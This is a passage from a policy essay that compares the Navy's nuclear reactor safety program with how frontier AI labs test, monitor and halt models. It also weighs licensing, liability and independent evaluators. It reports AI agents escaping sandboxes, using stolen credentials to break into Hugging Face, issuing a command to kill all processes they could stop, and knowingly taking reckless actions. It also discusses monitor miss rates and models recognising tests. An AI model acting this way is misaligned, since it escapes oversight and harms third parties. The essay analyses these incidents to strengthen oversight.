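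Evaluations, meaning standard tests of what a model can and will do, are the nearest thing AI has to these measurements, but developers often have no set limit to compare the scores with. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the next threshold for biological risk, but objects that nobody can tell what score would have crossed it. Developers can fix this without a theory of AI by writing down the limit before the test, even if the first limit is crude.

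Repeating the tests is a bigger problem for outsiders. The best evidence comes from real conversations, which are private. OpenAI acknowledges that this evidence is often available only to the company that built the model. Williams and colleagues found that public collections of chats gave weaker but still useful forecasts.

Interpretability research, which tries to determine what a model's internal activity represents, is a little like cutting open a used reactor core. Anthropic's analyses of Mythos 5 indicated that when the model took reckless actions for a user, it was aware that they were transgressive. Behavioral tests alone could not have distinguished this from an innocent mistake, and the distinction matters for choosing a remedy. But nobody has calibrated these methods as engineers calibrate a thermometer, and they can be expensive. In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, Frazier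 and Rozenshtein (2026) note that Anthropic's method for translating a model's internal processes into ordinary language needs vast amounts of computing power. They argue that the government underfunds such basic work. A national commission had called for $32 billion in non-defense AI research by fiscal 2026, but actual spending was about a tenth of that.

A safety case, the written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, can hold even when knowledge of the system is incomplete. If an agent has no connection to a company's bank account, the case that it won't empty the account doesn't depend on predicting its behavior. When the argument does depend on behavior, it is only as reliable as the tests. In September Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low," citing uncertainty after recent incidents in hacking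 tests. Anthropic was right to admit this, but without numbers nobody can tell how much the estimate rose.

The history of naval reactors is a reason to start writing AI standards now, but it gives no reason to expect that they will soon be as dependable as the Navy's. For now, the rules that control an agent's surroundings can be much stricter than the rules that describe the model itself.

### Raising a limit

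Suppose engineers want to raise a reactor's maximum power by 3 percent, and an AI developer wants to let an agent act on outside computer systems without asking a person each time.

| What a careful engineer would ask | Reactor | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What are we limiting? | The temperature of the hottest fuel | The actions the agent may take, and how often it takes a harmful one |
| Where does damage begin? | Laboratories heat and irradiate samples until they fail. | Testers know the failures they have found, but not how near the next one is. |
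| How good are the forecasts? | Engineers check the calculated temperatures against a working plant. | The best published forecasts are usually within a factor of two to five, with one error of 21. |
| Does the test match real use? | A prototype has the same kind of plant, under similar conditions. | The model is the same, but the tools may be simulated and the model may recognize the test. |
| What if we are wrong? | The plant has a remaining margin, and the crew can scram the reactor. | A monitor can pause the agent, if it notices in time. |
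| How will we learn more? | Engineers examine the used core. | Staff review what the agent did, until a new model replaces it. |

OpenAI faced a real version of the second decision after its model escaped the sandbox. It paused internal access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to follow its instructions for longer, and added the monitor. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

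A reactor engineer would want to know how many situations were in the small set, which OpenAI didn't say. By the rule of three, even a monitor that caught every bad action in 60 independent replays could be missing one in 20. The engineer would also question the severity ratings. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine. It did no harm only because the system timed out before executing it. Naval Reactors would have treated this as a near miss and required someone to explain why the next such command would also time out.

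OpenAI's evidence supported the limited access it granted much better than it would have supported wider access. It would also reasonably support letting an agent read files or draft changes for a person to approve, because people can catch or undo most such mistakes. Letting an agent move money or operate a power grid unsupervised would require showing a far lower failure rate than a small set of replays can demonstrate.

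## Which elements can a commercial AI lab adopt, and what would hold it to them?

When OpenAI restored access to the model that had escaped its sandbox, OpenAI's own employees judged the evidence, and the company wanted to use the model. Naval Reactors also judges its own work, but two cabinet secretaries must agree to cut its director's term short, and the Navy can't switch to a faster supplier. A frontier AI lab, meaning a company that develops the most capable general-purpose models, has no such protection. It can copy most of the program's rules, but will find them hard to keep when a rival pulls ahead.

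The leading labs adopted some similar rules in the summer and autumn of 2026, partly in response to failures. In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information for a task, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

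### One answerable person

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* splits the decision about whether a model is safe among three groups. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight. The company also splits its legal duties between an Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for complying with European rules, and an American one, which is responsible for complying with California's, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Each arrangement is normal for a large company, but "leadership" doesn't identify a particular person, and Rickover would have asked who was responsible after a failure.

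The chief executive of a commercial AI lab has to release products and raise money from investors, whereas the director of Naval Reactors has never needed investors. Most people would still name the chief executive, such as Sam Altman at OpenAI or Dario Amodei at Anthropic, as the lab's equivalent of the director. Both men understand the technology's risks and talk about them in public.

A lab that copied Naval Reactors would put one senior engineer in charge of a model's safety from its first training run until the company withdraws it. The same engineer would answer for the security of the weights, the training of the staff and every later incident, so an engineer who took a shortcut early on would have to deal with the consequences. The post would need a fixed term and pay that didn't rise with the share price. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) already sets a similar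 condition for outside evaluators, who shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. That reasoning applies at least as well to the employee who approves a release.

A board could create or abolish this post in an afternoon. Formal authority may also have little effect in a company that depends on its investors and staff. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, but investors objected, most employees threatened to leave, and the board took him back within five days. That year Anthropic set up a trust that would eventually have the power to choose most of the company's directors. The trust's members own no shares in the company. This is closer to the naval arrangement, though the trust isn't publicly known to have overruled the company's executives.

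### Independent checking

In October 2026 Anthropic brought six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, into its offices. It gave them company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). These employees are the closest equivalent in AI to the representatives Naval Reactors stations in shipyards.

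METR soon disagreed with its host in public. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 15 models was low, but METR thought they might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. Shipyard residents never publish their disagreements with the yard, so the AI version is more open in this respect.

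The public still can't check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had negotiated the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. That is a sensible compromise, but readers have to trust METR much as they have to trust Naval Reactors' classified safety analyses.

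Anthropic describes the evaluators' job as assessing, verifying and reporting. A naval representative could also stop an unsafe operation on the spot, and giving evaluators that power would be the biggest change. Rickover's representatives at the Shippingport power station had this power by contract, because the government owned the reactor. A lab could write a similar clause for its evaluators, limited to emergencies.

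Money is not the main obstacle. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, more than six times what Naval Reactors requested for its federal staff in 2026. But Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it a reason to hope the models are safe.

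OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR published its report in late August. METR also reviewed OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and in October reported gaps in it. OpenAI invited this scrutiny and can end it, whereas a shipyard can't remove the Naval Reactors representatives stationed there. However, companies that signed a White House accord in the autumn pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

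### Qualified staff

Nobody needs a license to train a frontier model, and no industry-wide exam tests whether the people who run one understand its safeguards. Of the naval program's elements, its qualification exams would add the most for the least money. Before starting a large training run, changing a monitor or approving a release, an employee would have to explain in writing why each safeguard exists, handle a simulated emergency and pass an oral exam before a board, any member of which could fail them.

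A full year of schooling, which the Navy gives its operators, would suit an AI lab badly. Anthropic announced at least six models between June and November 2026, so a course about one of them would soon be out of date. A lab would do better to teach how containment works, how tests can give misleading results and what went wrong in past incidents. The qualification would have to expire sooner than the Navy's, which lasts two years, because the tools change so fast.

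The operator is also harder to identify. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies, so an employee may approve work that no person has read. A naval watch officer supervises people who have qualified on the same plant, whereas an engineer supervising agents can rely only on test results. The exam should include an agent's work with deliberate flaws, to test whether the candidate finds them.

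OpenAI already tests its barriers by having teams of its models try to escape or reach the internet. A casualty drill would test the staff. Someone would stage an escape without warning, and an observer would record how long the staff took to notice, who hesitated and whom they called. A company could start these drills immediately. To avoid cheating like that at Charleston, it could rely mostly on oral questions and practical tests.

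### The power to halt

OpenAI has built something close to a reactor's emergency shutdown (scram) button. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a model's output in any research job within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system goes down. Reactor designers apply the same principle when they hold control rods up with magnets, so that a loss of power drops the rods into the core.

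The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to act. To shorten the delay before that decision, the system automatically pauses the work if a research model reaches the internet, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The model that posted its results on GitHub spent about an hour finding a way out. A 35-second stop would have been fast enough in that case if anyone had noticed in time, but it would be too slow against an agent that deletes a company's files with a single command.

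OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees, and release to the public. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. The Navy requires a similar sequence of permissions before a new reactor runs at power, but its joint test groups include an officer who will live beside the plant, and their decisions must be unanimous.

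OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at practice tasks, can continue. The company describes full safety cases, like those in aviation and nuclear power, as an "aspirational north star." This puts the burden of proof on the people who wish to proceed, as the Columbia investigators wanted NASA to do. But if a rough argument is acceptable until a rigorous one is possible, reviewers need to know the minimum standard it must meet.

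The naval version would add a list of people who may halt a job without asking a manager, including the most junior person on a night shift, and would require a written explanation before anyone restarted the work. Neither rule would disrupt a lab much until someone halted a job at an inconvenient time.

### Three halts in the autumn of 2026

OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after its monitors caught a research model using a configuration mistake to gain partial internet access. It promised to resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). EconoTimes attributes the decision to the company and names no individual. Under OpenAI's framework, the leadership would have made the decision, with oversight from the board's committee. No American agency had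 to approve the restart.

The pause lasted eleven days, but OpenAI may have lost less than that suggests. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that earlier that month, the company was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. It could have used some of the idle chips to serve customers. But eleven days without training is still a real loss when new models appear every few weeks.

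On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI announced it was holding back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorized behavior. The decision resembles Rickover's refusal of the *Skipjack*'s coolant pumps, though the *Skipjack* was almost a year late and OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November.

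The leadership could have overruled Jain, but nothing suggests that it wanted to. Altman was publicly calling for the industry to slow down at the time. A harder test would be a safety chief refusing to approve a model that the chief executive wants to release. NASA had a similar conflict in 2006, when its administrator overruled two officials who had declared the shuttle unready. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reported such a case, so outsiders don't know whose decision would stand.

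In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He said the company wanted better alignment and better security for its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his statement, in which he didn't specify who made the decision beyond "we".

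Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a much smaller estimate of the effect. A model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, suggests that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since the company's other research continues. Both can be right, because a delay can hurt a company substantially in the market and still give the public very little extra time.

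One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished training one set of models and would have used its chips for something else anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public. An evaluator inside the company could settle the question by checking the schedule from before the announcement.

Anthropic also agreed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by about two months. The wait is a modest version of Rickover's rule against committing ships to untried systems. It gives staff time to find a model's faults before that model helps build the next one.

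These halts show that commercial labs can stop, but each company chose when to stop, how long to stop and what evidence would end the halt. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

### Protected dissent

On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." The company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," but didn't specify what the researchers had done.

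The three disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed for how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies to preserve the ability to monitor AI, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also warned in the letter that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

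Both accounts could be partly true. A company can reasonably punish someone for mishandling secrets, and Naval Reactors would punish them more severely because many of its secrets are classified. Researchers can also reasonably believe that an evaluator needed what they shared. Without the details, outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth, and colleagues may not know either. Whatever the truth is, some colleagues will probably say less to evaluators for fear of being punished too. The same fear kept some sailors quiet about the cheating at Charleston.

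Naval Reactors avoids some of this confusion by settling in advance who reports what to whom. Its resident representatives speak privately with the director, and everyone in the shipyard knows it. A lab could list what its staff may tell evaluators and let the evaluators interview anyone alone. It could also adopt the naval rule that a written dissent goes to the decision-maker along with the recommendation. OpenAI has a partial version of this rule for incidents. Employees can propose that the company disclose an incident, and any disagreement goes to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are OpenAI leaders.

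But a company can't protect dissenters from itself. California's law on frontier AI protects some safety employees who report a serious danger to the authorities or to a manager, but it doesn't clearly cover conversations with a private evaluator. That gap is worth closing if labs are going to rely on evaluators. An outside arbitrator with clearance to see the evidence could also review dismissals of safety staff, which would protect the company from false accusations too.

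| Element | What labs have now | What the naval version would add | Can a company do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable person | Advisory groups, with a final decision by leadership | One engineer responsible for a model's whole life, with a fixed term and fixed pay | It can create the post but can't guarantee it. |
| Independent checking | Evaluators with employee-like access at Anthropic, and invited reviews at OpenAI | Permanent residents who can stop an unsafe operation | Partly. It can still redact findings or end the arrangement. |
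| Qualified staff | No common exam or license | Oral boards, emergency drills and regular requalification | Yes, at little cost. |
| Power to halt | A 35-second stop and staged reviews at OpenAI; voluntary delays at both labs | Junior staff who can halt work, and a fixed standard for restarting | Yes, until a halt becomes very expensive. |
| Protected dissent | Internal reporting channels and some legal protection | Written objections that reach the decision-maker before the decision | It can deliver the objection but can't credibly promise never to retaliate. |

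### Who has proposed the comparison, and who doubts it?

Proposals for AI usually draw on aviation or dangerous industries in general, and seldom on Naval Reactors. OpenAI's plan for safety cases mentions aviation and nuclear power. In June 2026 Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which can't carry passengers until they pass technical tests. For several years, some writers on AI safety have urged labs to study high-reliability organizations, including nuclear aircraft carriers.

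Some of the same writers doubt that much will transfer. They point out that carriers and hospitals repeat similar tasks and learn quickly when something goes wrong, whereas researchers try to do something new. If a lab copies expensive procedures that don't fit its work, people will skip steps, find that nothing goes wrong and get used to skipping them. The change is also slow. A hospital group in Iowa that adopted high-reliability methods took eight or nine years to reach its goal of no serious safety events, and its measure of success was rather vague. Many people at the labs expect AI to surpass human experts sooner than that.

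Investors are another difficulty. OpenAI and Anthropic are both heading toward stock market listings, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, and shareholders will notice what caution costs. That 20% is large compared with the shielding Rickover refused to remove, which weighed 100 tons but made up only two percent of a submarine's weight. The Navy also couldn't buy a submarine without that shielding from another company.

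Amodei (2026) thinks caution can also benefit a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in those practices. This is plausible for practices that recruits can see and that require little sacrifice. Pressure from recruits would do less to make a rival give up a fifth of its computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also objects that a company trying to stay ahead to set a good example pushes the others to go faster.

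Competition makes a lab's safety commitments conditional. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are reasonable, but the clause still ties OpenAI's standard partly to that of its least careful competitor. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting the framework. When OpenAI paused some of its work that month, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary.

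Money can't quickly give a lab long-serving staff. Many of Rickover's headquarters engineers stayed for more than twenty years. OpenAI dates from 2015 and Anthropic from 2021, so nobody can have worked at either company for even twelve years. People also leave over disagreements about safety, so labs lose the staff most likely to object next time. Labs could compensate by writing down the reasons for their decisions, as naval engineers do in their "Why?" documents.

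The most serious objection is that founders judge their own product. Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." He may well mean it, but stopping would then depend on people changing their minds after they have spent years on the project, become rich from it and told the world it can succeed. Rickover warned Congress about this kind of hope, and the *La Jolla* incident suggests that he could be overconfident himself.

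### Licensing

A license would require every American lab to meet the same standard, so caution would no longer put a company behind its domestic competitors. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) describes a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's that Amodei proposed in June. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research, which could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

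By November Amodei wanted the government to be able to block internal training and use as well as public releases. A license covering only commercial products wouldn't have applied to the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were undergoing an internal test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for stronger public institutions that can test models before release.

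Officials could misuse the power to block dangerous models, for example by threatening a company that has annoyed the government. Amodei would limit the power to the four dangers and require a defined administrative process. Lifland supports the power but thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable, given the state of risk assessment. Without agreed limits for test scores, officials could justify approving almost any model, and companies could challenge almost any refusal.

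A license also needs a regulator willing to enforce it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission let the Davis-Besse reactor keep running after its owner objected to the cost of an early shutdown. An AI regulator would face richer companies that know far more than it does about their own models. Its rules also wouldn't bind Chinese labs, so delays would bring complaints that America was falling behind.

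### Liability and insurance

Liability requires less government expertise, because a court can wait until harm has occurred and then judge whether the company took reasonable care. Amodei wants AI companies to remain responsible for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with every regulation. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but thinks it isn't enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned.

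A lab's financial interests diverge from the public's mainly for the worst accidents. A company can lose no more than it is worth, so its owners have no more reason to fear a disaster costing ten times that amount than one that just bankrupts it. A lab that expects to lose the race anyway has even less to fear. Liability may work well for smaller incidents. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 cases in which its agents had escaped from testing environments. The state is seeking a court order requiring safeguards, so lawsuits can also be used before a catastrophe happens.

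Insurers could also inspect labs regularly, since a lab that has to buy cover must satisfy its insurer. Nuclear insurers use INPO's standards when setting premiums. But they insure a few types of reactor with decades of records, while an AI insurer would have to price a model that is a few weeks old. It might base premiums on things it can verify, such as how quickly the lab can call a halt, the qualifications of its staff and whether evaluators can see everything. Congress could also make every lab contribute to the cost of a disaster at any one of them, as reactor owners must, which would give each lab a reason to care about the others' safety.

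Lawsuits would have the side effect of discouraging written objections, which would damage the naval method. Rickover wanted engineers to put their objections in writing, but a plaintiff's lawyer will ask for those documents first, so a company's own lawyers may advise its engineers to discuss their doubts by phone. Courts could reduce the problem by treating a recorded and answered objection as evidence of care, but companies would still have reason to avoid a record of any objection they ignored.

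### A body like INPO

INPO, the nuclear industry's private inspection body, worked because reactor owners suffered from one another's accidents and knew the government could close a plant. AI labs meet the first condition to some extent, because a serious accident at one would probably bring restrictions on all of them. They don't yet meet the second, because they have no regulator like the NRC.

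Competition is the larger obstacle. An inspector on loan from a rival would see the training methods that Anthropic redacted from METR's report to keep them from competitors. Nonprofit evaluators avoid this problem, but they lack the authority of a fellow engineer who has run the same kind of system. An annual meeting of chief executives would also be very small, since there are only a handful of leading labs, and those attending might find it easier to excuse one another than to embarrass a colleague.

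Altman told his staff in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, though Siddiqui notes that agreement could be difficult. Even if the labs agreed, jointly limiting what they produce may break antitrust law unless the government approves. A body that began by sharing incident reports would avoid much of that risk. It could warn the other labs within hours about the weakness that let one lab's agents escape. The operators at Three Mile Island never got an equivalent warning about their relief valve. Sharing reports would cost little and reveal few secrets, so the labs have no good reason to delay it until they agree on the body's other functions.

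### A government-run project

The most complete way to copy Naval Reactors would be to put frontier AI under one public organization, with a protected director and no domestic rivals. Nobody would have to release a model to satisfy investors, and the director could hold one back for a year.

The naval comparison supports this idea less than it seems to, because the Soviet submarine fleet and the Army's SL-1 reactor were government projects too. A government project would also still compete with foreign ones. Amodei opposes a full stop partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first, and a defense department would face that pressure at least as strongly as a company does. Secrecy would probably increase. METR can now publish a disagreement with Anthropic, but a cleared reviewer on a classified project might not be able to share one outside the project.

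A state AI project would also concentrate power in a way that naval reactors never did, because a very capable AI model could help whoever controls it to watch, persuade or attack people on a large scale. If the project's director and the president agreed to misuse the model, there might be no rival lab or outside customer to notice.

The government could take over a smaller part of the work. It owns the test reactor that naval engineers use, and private manufacturers build the components. It could also own secure facilities for testing AI models and employ the people who run them, while companies kept building the models. The testers would have no shares in the labs and no product to release, and a lab that disliked their findings couldn't end their contract.
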